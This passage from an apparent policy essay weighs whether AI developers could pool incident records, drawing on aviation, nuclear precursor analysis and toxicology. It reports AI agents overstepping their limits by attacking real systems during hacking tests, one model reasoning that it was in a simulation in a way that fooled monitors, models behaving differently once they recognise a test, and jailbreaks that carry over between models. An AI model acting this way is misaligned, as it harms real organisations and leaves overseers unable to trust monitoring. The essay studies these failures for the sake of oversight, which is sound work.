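| The six runs found in July | 141,006 hacking-test runs with possible internet access | 1 in 23,500 |
| AISI's ten runs | 122 runs of one exercise with internet access allowed | 1 in 12 |

Even the rate of 1 in 23,500 is provisional, because the first search missed some transcripts, including that of the January run, so both the count and the divisor were too small. A better divisor would be the number of runs in which the connection was actually open, but Anthropic has not given that number. Hours of activity might also be a fairer measure than runs, because a test that ends after an hour gives a model much less opportunity to go wrong. The seven runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each, and Irregular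 says that trouble usually came late, often after hundreds of steps.

The last row of the table comes from AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI ran its exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (about 3%). AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, and in a number of runs faulty instructions made it appear that the task had no legitimate solution. The results therefore can't be compared with Anthropic's own rate or applied to ordinary use. But they are proper rates, with a known number of runs and stated conditions, and a pool could ask every member to report its tests this way.

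A large count of events can mislead as easily as a small one if the total it came from is unknown. On September 26, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of events in which models had taken steps evaluators would consider problematic. Some came from real-world use and some from tests designed to provoke bad behavior. Many of the attempts had failed, and most were not known to have caused harm. Mills's sources said that the companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, but dividing the events by the runs would not give a valid rate, because the events did not all come from those runs.

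The report shows that AI developers have data to pool. Its tens of thousands of mostly harmless events are the kind of material that airlines collect. It is harder to tell whether such events can help estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

### What the public databases leave out

Several organizations already collect AI incidents from public sources, but it is hard to count events this way. The OECD runs a monitor that gathers incidents from the news, and the Meta case appears in at least four of its entries, so adding up entries would count that one breach at least four times. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) classes it as harm to property, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports that no damage occurred. OECD's *Meta Fined for AI-Driven Harm to Children and AI Model Security Breach*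 (2026) combines it with an unrelated court ruling, and OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) groups it with the cases at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Careful editing can remove the duplicates, but it can't supply missing detail about causes. News reports seldom include the transcript, the model's written reasoning, the permissions it had or the safeguards that were running. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) tried to get more detail from public sources. They collected 602 candidate events involving AI agents, which are systems that take actions through software tools, and merged duplicates to leave 487 records. Each record needs a source and a supporting quotation, and has fields that general databases do not consistently require, such as how much autonomy the agent had, which tools it could use, how the event began and whether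 a safeguard worked. If the sources don't settle a point, the curators mark it as unknown.

The registry can't provide failure rates because it doesn't count how often agents worked without trouble. Even the share of its records that involve harm depends on who publishes. Among generative systems in which the agent itself acted, 24% of records involved actual harm, but the share rises to 40% if the ten largest sources are removed. NASA similarly warns that the pilot reports it collects cannot show how often a problem occurs. To calculate failure rates, AI developers would have to use their own transcripts.

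The registry also contains very few near misses that didn't involve an attacker. Of its 92 safety failures without an attacker, 87 caused real harm. In aviation, harmless deviations vastly outnumber accidents. It would be surprising if the reverse were true of AI agents, so it is more likely that their harmless failures rarely become public.

Kumar and colleagues suggest using the registry to check what developers' tests leave out. Their example is InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents. Every case depends on an attacker, so the set covers none of the 92 failures that happened without one. A developer can use a finding like that without knowing failure rates.

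*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the wider system of definitions, monitoring and reporting, and found no widely adopted way of tracking near misses in AI. Some definitions exclude them. The EU's AI Act, for example, defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already happened, so AISI's case, in which investigators found no resulting harm, would probably not qualify. There is also no agreement on whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, which Irregular and its critics disputed.

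As a remedy, they propose monitoring guidelines and a standard reporting template. They want monitoring to preserve the context of an event, including the agent's actions, changes to its task or permissions, and the company's decisions about safeguards. They also caution against relying on automatic detection alone, citing a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

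### Why existing records go unused

A template helps only if companies keep the records, let someone see them and act on what they contain. Sometimes companies fail to keep the records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people working through outside vendors had around 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models while a setting kept the filters from blocking anything and stopped the system from logging flagged exchanges for review. The raw transcripts still existed, but anyone looking for misuse would have had to search them from scratch. An airline would be in a similar position if its flight recorders worked but it had not installed the software that flags unusual flights.

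More often the records exist but outsiders cannot see them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, wants independent investigators to be able to read complete transcripts, interview staff, run the models involved and search training data. OpenAI gave outsiders part of this access after the Hugging Face intrusion. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers events from June 26 to July 13. Anthropic's broader agreement with METR runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and allows staff to share confidential information.

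Four rivals, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gave sensitive, non-public information to the same trusted third party, METR, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. This arrangement is already close to a small safety data pool, although it was a single exercise rather than a continuous flow of records.

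Privacy is a separate obstacle. Conversations with a chatbot can include medical problems, business plans and other people's secrets, and Sidhu and colleagues note that removing names may not prevent someone from identifying the user. This limits what developers can share from ordinary use, however many users they have. Test transcripts are easier to share because they usually involve no customer. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, and the sources it names are mostly tests and training. Developers could start by sharing transcripts like these, as drug companies started with data from control animals. Some transcripts would still need editing. Anthropic held back most of the transcripts from its July incidents to protect the organizations its models had reached.

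The right people may also have the records and misread them. In July, Anthropic judged that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' behavior, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. It had changed its mind by September, after its researchers restarted the models from points partway through the transcripts, changed the evidence they saw and checked whether they behaved differently. Mythos 5 mostly carried on even when there were clearer signs that the systems were real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that favored finishing its task. A rival that relied only on the July post would have fixed its test environments and perhaps left its models unchanged.

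The same problem affects automatic monitoring. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. Flight recorders don't have this weakness, since aircraft don't explain their own behavior. Analysts using a pool of transcripts would need to give more weight to what models did than to the reasons they gave.

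OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion and did not act on them. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity on June 27. On-call staff investigated the alert and decided that the test could continue. The FAA's reviewers had responded in much the same way to the hazard reports from Washington's airport. If OpenAI had submitted the June alert to a shared pool, someone else might have been more worried by it, but staff who let the test continue might not have thought the alert worth reporting.

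## Can pooled records estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened?

AI developers have plenty of events to pool, but none as severe as the ones people worry about most, such as an AI system causing thousands of deaths. This makes the fifth step of pooling, linking a pattern to serious harm, especially hard. We can learn almost nothing about the risk by adding up every developer's years without a catastrophe. Airlines and nuclear regulators have a milder version of this problem, and they handle it by studying precursors. That works only if someone understands how a precursor could lead to a disaster, and for AI this is only partly understood.

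### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose that a system goes through n independent trials, each with the same chance p of a catastrophe. The chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is small if p is large. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would have made the clean record less than 5% likely. The 95% upper bound on the risk is therefore the value of p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

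Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result called the rule of three.

By the rule of three, ten million flights without a crash give a 95% upper bound of 3 in 10 million on the risk per flight. The record for frontier AI is much shorter if a trial is one developer operating for one year. Six developers with two catastrophe-free years each have only 12 firm-years. The rule of three is rough for so few trials, so the bound should come from the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/12), which gives about 22% per developer per year. The actual risk may be far lower, but 12 firm-years without a catastrophe are too few to rule out a risk just below 22%.

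| Record without a catastrophe | Trials | 95% upper bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ten million flights | 10,000,000 | 3 in 10 million per flight |
| One developer for two years | 2 | 78% a year |
| Six developers for two years | 12 | 22% a year |
| Six developers for 500 years | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 a year |

Six firms collect trials six times as fast as one, so pooling can lower the bound at most sixfold. Even that assumes that all six firms run the same risk. Suppose that an estimate from one firm's record alone has a variance of s² due to luck, and that the firms' true risks vary around their average with a variance of v. If a firm uses the six-firm average as an estimate of its own risk, the variance of its error is

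s²/6 + 5v/6.

More data shrinks s², but 5v/6 remains because it comes from real differences between the firms. If the firms are identical, v is zero and pooling cuts the variance to a sixth. If v is a fifth of s², pooling cuts it to a third, and if v equals s², the average is no better than the firm's own record. A firm can do somewhat better by giving its own record extra weight. When v equals s², the best weighting cuts the variance by about 40%.

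Pooling doesn't help estimate the chance that at least one of the six firms will cause a catastrophe next year. However many firms were operating, the record for the world as a whole covers only two years, both without a catastrophe, so the bound on that chance is 78%.

Counting conversations instead of years doesn't solve the problem either. With more than a billion users, n would be very large, so the bound on the risk per conversation, 3/n, would be very small. But if the next year brings another n conversations, a risk of 3/n in each would still mean an average of three catastrophes, or more if use is growing.

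### The limits of testing

Engineers faced the same problem with aircraft software in the early 1990s. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a program that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this limit would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once, in effect pooling their records, would cut the average wait for a first failure to 114 years.

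Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also asked whether testers could fix each bug as they found it and extrapolate the improvement. They fitted a trend to the bug records of six programs. Even if the trend continued, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Software that acts rarely but runs quickly is an exception. If a program handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing is enough. AI developers can also run many short tests in parallel. This helps with failures that show up in short tests, but the agents that attacked real systems in 2026 tended to do so late in runs lasting many hours.

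Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They imagined an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. The observer should then think that the chance of another t hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After watching a program run without failure, an observer with no earlier reason to trust it can give only even odds that it will run as long again without failing. Even odds of a billion more failure-free hours would therefore require watching a billion first, which takes about 114,000 years. An observer who already trusts the program can reach the same confidence sooner, but most of that confidence then comes from the earlier trust rather than from the test.

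Experience with similar products gives only limited evidence about a new one. If a development method has succeeded all n times it was used, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After six good models, there would still be a 1 in 8 chance that the seventh falls short. Littlewood and Strigini thought this estimate was probably optimistic, because nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. The same doubt applies to AI models, which developers replace often.

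These limits apply to extremely low failure rates. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini agree that testing can support modest targets. Pooled tests could show that some failure happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, but not that a catastrophe is a one-in-a-billion event.

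### How nuclear regulators use precursors

Airlines and nuclear plants also have too few disasters for analysts to estimate the risk from them, so analysts count precursors instead. The most explicit method is the Accident Sequence Precursor program of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC set it up in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

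NRC staff use the event reports that nuclear plants file to estimate how close each event came to damaging a reactor's core. They map the failures that occurred onto accident sequences in a risk model, then calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. If equipment was broken but nothing had yet put the reactor in danger, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, though the threshold is higher for some events.

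For example, the South Texas 1 reactor lost its outside power supply on July 24, 2024. The reactor shut down automatically, and its diesel generators and backup water pumps started. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, puts the chance that such an event would have ended in core damage at 4 in a million. A simplified path with invented factors shows how analysts can get a number like this:

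1. All the diesel generators fail: 1 in 1,000.
2. With the generators out, the steam-driven water pump also fails: 1 in 25.
3. With the generators and the pump out, the crew cannot restore power before the core overheats: 1 in 10.

Multiplying the three gives 1 in 250,000, or 4 in a million. A full risk model adds up many such paths.

Each factor has to be conditional on the failures before it, because safeguards can fail together. At the same site in 1993, a diesel generator and the steam-driven pump failed together while another generator was out of service for maintenance. If safeguards share a weakness, an analyst who treats their failures as unrelated will get a total that is too low.

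The method doesn't require a record of meltdowns because each factor describes something more common, such as a generator that doesn't start. Pooling helps most here because one plant may have few such failures, but all the plants together have enough to estimate a rate.

Only a few events contribute much to the total risk. Of 165 reports from 2024, NRC staff screened out 141 and analyzed 24. They identified ten precursors, one of which came from an inspection rather than a report. From 2015 to 2024 they found 74 precursors, and two of these accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Counting precursors would have given each of those two the same weight as each of the other 72.

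### Is there a fixed ratio of small accidents to large ones?

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked on safety for an insurance company, proposed that for every major injury at work there are 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. If small AI failures and catastrophes occurred in a fixed ratio like this, developers would not need a risk model to estimate how often to expect a catastrophe. They could count the small failures in their pooled records and divide by the ratio.

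Critics of Heinrich object that minor and major accidents often have different causes. A chemical plant can prevent nearly all slips and cuts and still explode, because non-slip floors don't keep pipes from corroding.

The nuclear records don't show a constant ratio either. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that the precursor program evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005.

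| Calculated chance of core damage | Events above this level |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 262 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 237 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 166 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
| 1 in 100 | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 3 |

Raising the level tenfold reduces the count by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. This is only indirect evidence about Heinrich's ratio, because the levels are calculated risks rather than injuries. The counts at the highest levels are also very small.

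A ratio also depends on what people count as a small event, as the conflicting counts of close encounters near Washington's airport showed. It may still be useful for a single hazard with a fixed definition and known causes, but nobody can apply a ratio from factory injuries to AI.

### What precursor analysis would need from AI

To use the nuclear method, AI developers would need known paths to disaster and precursors that share the disaster's causes. In one possible path, an AI agent escapes a restricted environment, monitoring fails to stop it, the agent gains enough access to do serious damage, and people do not regain control in time.

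Pooled records could help estimate the chance of the early steps toward a catastrophe. Developers could report how often their models take unsanctioned action in tests, as AISI did, and compare how often their monitors catch it. But nobody has records of the final steps at catastrophic scale. If experts' guesses for the last step range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000, the final estimate will vary at least a thousandfold, however precisely the pool measures the early steps.

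The safeguards may also fail together. In the Mythos 5 incident, the mistaken reasoning that led the model to attack would also have fooled Anthropic's new monitors. According to Littlewood and Strigini, versions of an ordinary program written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so having several helps much less than it would if they failed independently. Developers who use one language model to watch another should expect the two models to share failures in a similar way.

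Many of the failures that a pool could collect have little to do with catastrophe. Knowing that a chatbot invented a historical date probably does little to help predict whether an agent would resist being shut down. A record of an agent hiding a small mistake from its supervisors would be more useful, because the same tendency could matter when the stakes are higher. According to Sidhu and colleagues, California's law SB 53 already requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is harmed. The rule excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it.

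Computer intrusions are a more promising place to start because security teams already describe them as a series of stages and record many of them. Even an incomplete path can show which safeguard fails most often, so a pool could help developers rank their problems long before anyone could calculate the total risk.

### Forecasting rare behavior from smaller samples

Developers may be able to estimate some of the early factors without waiting for failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this by measuring how close a model comes to misbehaving. A model that nearly always refuses a query may still comply once in 10,000 attempts. The paper calls this chance the query's elicitation probability, p, and researchers can measure it even when the model passes every test.

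They then look at the queries with the highest values. They convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and write S for the share of queries with a higher score. Among the riskiest queries, log S falls roughly along a straight line as ψ rises:

log S ≈ aψ + b.

Researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. With 1,000 test queries, for example, they can observe the scores of the riskiest 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and use them to predict the score of the riskiest 1 in 100,000.

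Jones and colleagues tested this with machine-written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, they used the probability of one specific harmful answer as a stand-in for harmful answers in general. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this task, 72% were that close, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the test sets, and the queries in both came from the same source.

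In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show why that last condition matters. They tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by nearly two orders of magnitude. They explain that a forecast can fail badly if deployment includes a rare type of input that the test set lacks. If one prompt in a hundred million is dangerous, a test of a million prompts will probably miss it, while a deployment of ten billion will include about a hundred.

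Schwarzer and Niekum train the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two simple settings, a password-guarding game and a grid with traps. A gentler version of the training helped less on the toxic prompts. Pooling could also help, since one developer may already have seen a type of input missing from another's tests. A few unusual prompts may help more than millions of ordinary ones.

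To make its tests more like real use, OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has a new model write another. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior, using about 1.3 million conversations. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) looked at behaviors whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. In the categories that allowed a comparison, the simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. Its worst forecast for that model underestimated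 the frequency of "calculator hacking" by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, a model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search.

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behavior rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a service handled a billion messages a day, behavior slightly rarer than that could occur almost 5,000 times a day.

Other researchers deliberately make failures more common. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for how likely the original would have been to give each one. With 500 samples they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They also found that harmless changes in a query's wording could shift the probability by orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one query is a poor guide to the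 next. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that such estimates can collapse if the altered model rarely fails in some of the ways the original does. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (October 2026) still described this research as being "at an early stage".

All these methods estimate how often a model produces a certain kind of output. They could supply probabilities for the start of an accident path, but the chance that a dangerous answer or action leads to a catastrophe has to be estimated separately.

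### When the first event may be the last, or the risk reacts

Aviation analysts could correct their risk estimates after each crash. If an AI catastrophe killed nearly everyone or left people permanently unable to control AI, nobody could use it to improve later estimates.

A clean record is less informative about a catastrophe that would leave nobody to read it. Anyone who reads the records will find zero such catastrophes, whether the risk was high or low. The rule of three assumes that an observer could also have found a bad record, so its upper bound on the risk may be too low here. Philosophers disagree about how much to correct for this. The problem doesn't arise for catastrophes that most people would survive.

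Attackers pose a different problem because they respond to safeguards. Pilots do not make more mistakes on one landing approach because a safety team has learned to prevent them on another. But people trying to misuse a model drop the prompts that fail and share the ones that work, so a failure that was one in a million last month can become routine. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts do not cover attackers who adapt. Against such attackers, a quick warning about a new method is more useful than a failure rate, and the Frontier Model Forum's channel already carries such warnings.

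A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 identified traditional tests as tests almost 100% of the time, while it mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. A model that behaved well whenever it recognized a test could build up a long clean record that is weak evidence of how it behaves in real use. Tests that replay real conversations reduce this problem, since GPT-5.2 labeled only 5.1% of them as tests. But a model might still misbehave only when given an opportunity that no replayed conversation contains. If developers train a model until a reported precursor disappears, they may have removed the dangerous tendency or only its visible signs.

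Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing systems that don't need extremely reliable software. They cite British nuclear guidelines that barred engineers from assuming safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Engineers who needed more safety had to add separate safeguards. AI developers could do the same by limiting what a model can reach, using barriers that don't depend on the model behaving as intended. By the rule of three, about 30,000 clean trials would show that a barrier fails less than once in 10,000 attempts. Six companies could run that many between them, as long as they tested the same barrier and the models made real attempts to get past it.

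## Does the technology change too fast for shared lessons to stay useful?

Frontier AI changes so fast that many lessons about a particular model go out of date within months. Developers could not build up a pool of such lessons over decades the way aviation has. But they would still gain from seeing one another's current evidence, and some lessons, especially about test environments and access controls, stay useful after the models they came from are replaced.

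### Airliners last decades, models about a year

The Boeing 737 entered airline service in 1968 and is still in production. Boeing has redesigned it several times, and one new version, the 737 MAX, brought a new hazard, but airlines can use much of what they learn about an aircraft for a long time. *The global commercial aircraft fleet* (2025), from the airlines' trade association IATA, puts the average age of the world's airliners at 15 years. A shortage of new aircraft has raised that figure, but it was already 13 before the pandemic. Rival airlines also fly the same types of aircraft, with the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737 families making up over 90% of single-aisle jets.

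AI models are withdrawn much sooner after release. The table's release dates come from endoflife.date, a community-run tracker, and its withdrawal dates come from the same tracker, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's shutdown schedule.

| Model | Released | Withdrawn | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | October 2026 | 43 months |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 months |
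| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 (planned) | 16 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months |

These dates apply to developers' services for programmers, and some cloud companies keep models running on their own schedules. The table also leaves out design and training time, which developers rarely publish. Even so, the gap is large. Boeing's newest large jet, the 777X, first flew in 2020 and isn't expected to carry passengers until 2027, so its flight testing alone will have lasted longer than GPT-4 was available.

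Developers release a model's successors long before they withdraw it. Anthropic released eight Opus models between May 2025 and September 2026, on average 70 days apart. By the time it retired Opus 4, it had released five newer ones. OpenAI's main numbered models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6.2 in November 2026, came out on average 58 days apart, according to endoflife.date. Some of these releases may be the previous model with more training rather than a new generation, but outsiders usually can't tell how much has changed.

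The pace of improvement has also increased. After eleven weeks of research at Anthropic, METR estimated in November 2026 that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the benchmark result behind this estimate, that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that much of the evidence involves tasks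 with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

### How much evidence can a pool build up?

A simple model shows what fast change does to a pool. Suppose that each release yields n units of useful evidence, and that a share r of the existing evidence still applies to the next release. After two releases the usable stock is n + rn, after three it is n + rn + r²n, and so on. If r is less than 1, the total levels off at

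n / (1 − r).

Half of a batch of evidence has gone out of date after ln 0.5 / ln r releases. The last column of the table converts this into time, assuming a release every 70 days.

| Share still relevant at the next release (r) | Limit of the usable stock | Half the evidence is out of date after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20n | 13.5 releases, or 2.6 years |
| 0.8 | 5n | 3.1 releases, or 7 months |
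| 0.5 | 2n | 1 release, or 70 days |

When r is 0.5, a pool that has run for twenty years holds hardly more usable evidence than one that has run for one year. Fast change hurts a pool by limiting how much it can gain from evidence collected in earlier years.

Rapid change doesn't reduce the relative gain from sharing. Suppose six similar firms each produce n units of evidence per release, and a fraction r of the evidence's value carries over to each new release. If the firms can fully use one another's evidence, each can accumulate up to 6n/(1 − r) units, six times what it could collect alone, whatever the value of r. If only half of each rival's evidence applies to a firm's own models, the firm still has 3.5 times as much as it would alone. A developer whose old records are nearly worthless has few other sources of evidence, which makes its rivals' current records more attractive.

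The pool has to share lessons quickly, because evidence that reaches members d releases late keeps only rᵈ of its value. A seven-month delay is about three releases, so a lesson keeps an eighth of its value if r is 0.5 and 86% if r is 0.95. The fix for collision alerts at Denver's airport took about a decade, or 52 releases at Anthropic's recent rate. At that pace, aviation's slowest, even a durable lesson with r at 0.95 would keep only about 7% of its value.

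Faster progress could lower r itself. If releases stayed 70 days apart but each was twice as large a step, a lesson that used to keep 95% of its value per release might keep 0.95², or about 90%. The limit on the usable stock would then fall from 20n to about 10n. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the speed-up could compound as better models help build their successors. If it did, r might keep falling, and the usable stock could shrink even as the pool collected more records.

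Using a single value of r is a simplification, because some lessons go out of date much faster than others. Suppose that 90% of new records have an r of 0.5 and the other 10% have an r of 0.95. The stock then levels off at 0.9 × 2n + 0.1 × 20n, or 3.8n, and more than half of it comes from the durable 10%. A pool's long-term value may therefore depend more on whether it collects durable records than on how many records it collects.

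### Which lessons last?

The hacking tests of 2026 are the best evidence that lessons can stay useful as the technology changes. The configuration error that left internet access open in Irregular's tests had caused an incident by January, but the companies did not learn of the error until July. Anthropic released four new Opus models in between, and the error persisted because it was in the supplier's test environment rather than in any model. A warning in January would still have been useful to Anthropic and its rivals in July.

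Lessons about oversight probably last at least as long. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff looked into an alert about suspicious activity and let the test continue. The FAA's reviewers made a similar mistake with reports about helicopters. The person who receives an alert needs the authority and the inclination to stop a test, and neither has much to do with which model is running.

Some lessons about access controls stay useful for longer than others. A rule that a test machine must have no route to the internet applies to any model. Evidence that a particular barrier held is less useful for later models, because a more capable one may find a way through, so developers would have to test the barrier again.

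Even the tools for testing models go out of date. OpenAI made its model evaluation platform read-only and scheduled it to shut down on November 30, 2026. Anthropic has removed the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, from the latest version of its programming interface. A tester using that version could no longer exactly follow a rival's procedure that specifies a temperature.

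Lessons about how a particular model behaves should go out of date fastest, but the evidence is mixed. In AISI's hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other five models never did. So the same kind of failure appeared in two developers' models, but its frequency in one was a poor guide to its frequency in the other. Frequencies may carry over better between models from the same company. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI's elaborate replay of past conversations predicted misbehavior no better overall than assuming the new model would behave like the old one.

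Attacks often carry over between developers. In 2023, Zou and colleagues generated strings of odd-looking text that made small open models comply with harmful requests. The same strings often worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, though rarely on Anthropic's Claude 2. In 2025, a team that included Zou reported on a public contest in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules. Attacks that beat one model often beat others, and more capable models were not reliably harder to attack. This suggests that attacks are worth reporting to rivals, and that a new release will not necessarily fix the weakness. A developer can still quickly block a known attack, which is good for safety but makes the record of that attack obsolete.

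Some traits may also pass from one model to the next through training data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had started from different base models. Developers often train new models partly on text written by older ones, so a flaw could persist without anyone noticing it by reading the data. This would make an old record of a flaw more useful for a model's descendants than for a rival's products.

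Withdrawing a model may also prevent other researchers from checking the pool's records on it. Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, researchers lose access to it for "ongoing and comparative studies". It has promised to preserve the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and hopes to make old models available again someday. In the meantime, a pool could ask members to let approved investigators run retired models. That would be cheaper than keeping them open to the public, and it would let analysts check whether an old failure has gone or people have just stopped testing for it.

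### New molecules, old mechanisms

Drug companies' products also keep changing, since every candidate drug is a new molecule. Toxicologists still pool records of old compounds to predict what new ones will do, because similar molecules often have similar effects. The eTRANSAFE findings on skin damage, for example, could help a company choose test animals for a new kinase inhibitor.

Chemically similar drugs can carry different risks. The allergy drug terfenadine could cause dangerous heart rhythms, especially in patients who took it with certain other medicines, and its maker withdrew it from the US market in 1998. The body converts terfenadine into a closely related molecule, fexofenadine, which relieves allergies without that danger. A toxicologist judging by structure alone might have expected both to be harmful. The more durable lesson was the mechanism by which terfenadine causes harm,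 which is blocking a channel that heart cells use to reset between beats. Companies now routinely check new compounds for this effect, including compounds with very different structures.

AI developers could look for mechanisms in the same way. "This prompt gets past model X" is a fact about one product, whereas a developer can test a new model for something closer to a mechanism, such as "Agents that believe they are in a simulation may attack real systems." It can take a lot of work to get from the first kind of statement to the second, as Anthropic's change of mind about its July incidents shows.

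Developers don't have a good equivalent of chemical similarity. The owl experiment suggests that a shared base model matters, and shared training data or methods probably matter too, but companies guard these details most closely. Drug companies faced the same conflict and often withheld the chemical structure, which makes it harder to predict from similarity. Records can become less sensitive with age, so a developer might release far more about a model it had already retired. By then, though, the records would be losing their value to others for much the same reason. A pool could still use the durable lessons after the commercial secrets around them no longer mattered.

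### Threat data that expires in hours

Computer security is closer to AI in its pace of change than aviation or pharmaceuticals are. Banks, power companies and other industries share news of attacks through information sharing and analysis centers, which the US government began to promote in 1998. Much of what they share goes out of date quickly, such as the internet addresses that attackers use or the digital fingerprints of malicious files. Verizon's 2015 report on data breaches found that 75% of the attacks it examined spread from the first victim to the second within a day, and over 40% within an hour. A warning that takes a week to write would come too late for most victims of such attacks.

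Firms responded by automating the exchange. They also share information that stays useful longer. In 2013 the security analyst David Bianco ranked the clues attackers leave by how hard it is for attackers to change them. Attackers can alter a file's fingerprint almost instantly and get a new internet address easily, but changing their methods means learning to work differently. An AI pool could divide its work in the same way, with an automatic feed for new jailbreaks and slower studies of why agents escape their test environments. The Frontier Model Forum's channel already carries news of jailbreaks, so rapid change alone doesn't prevent developers from sharing.

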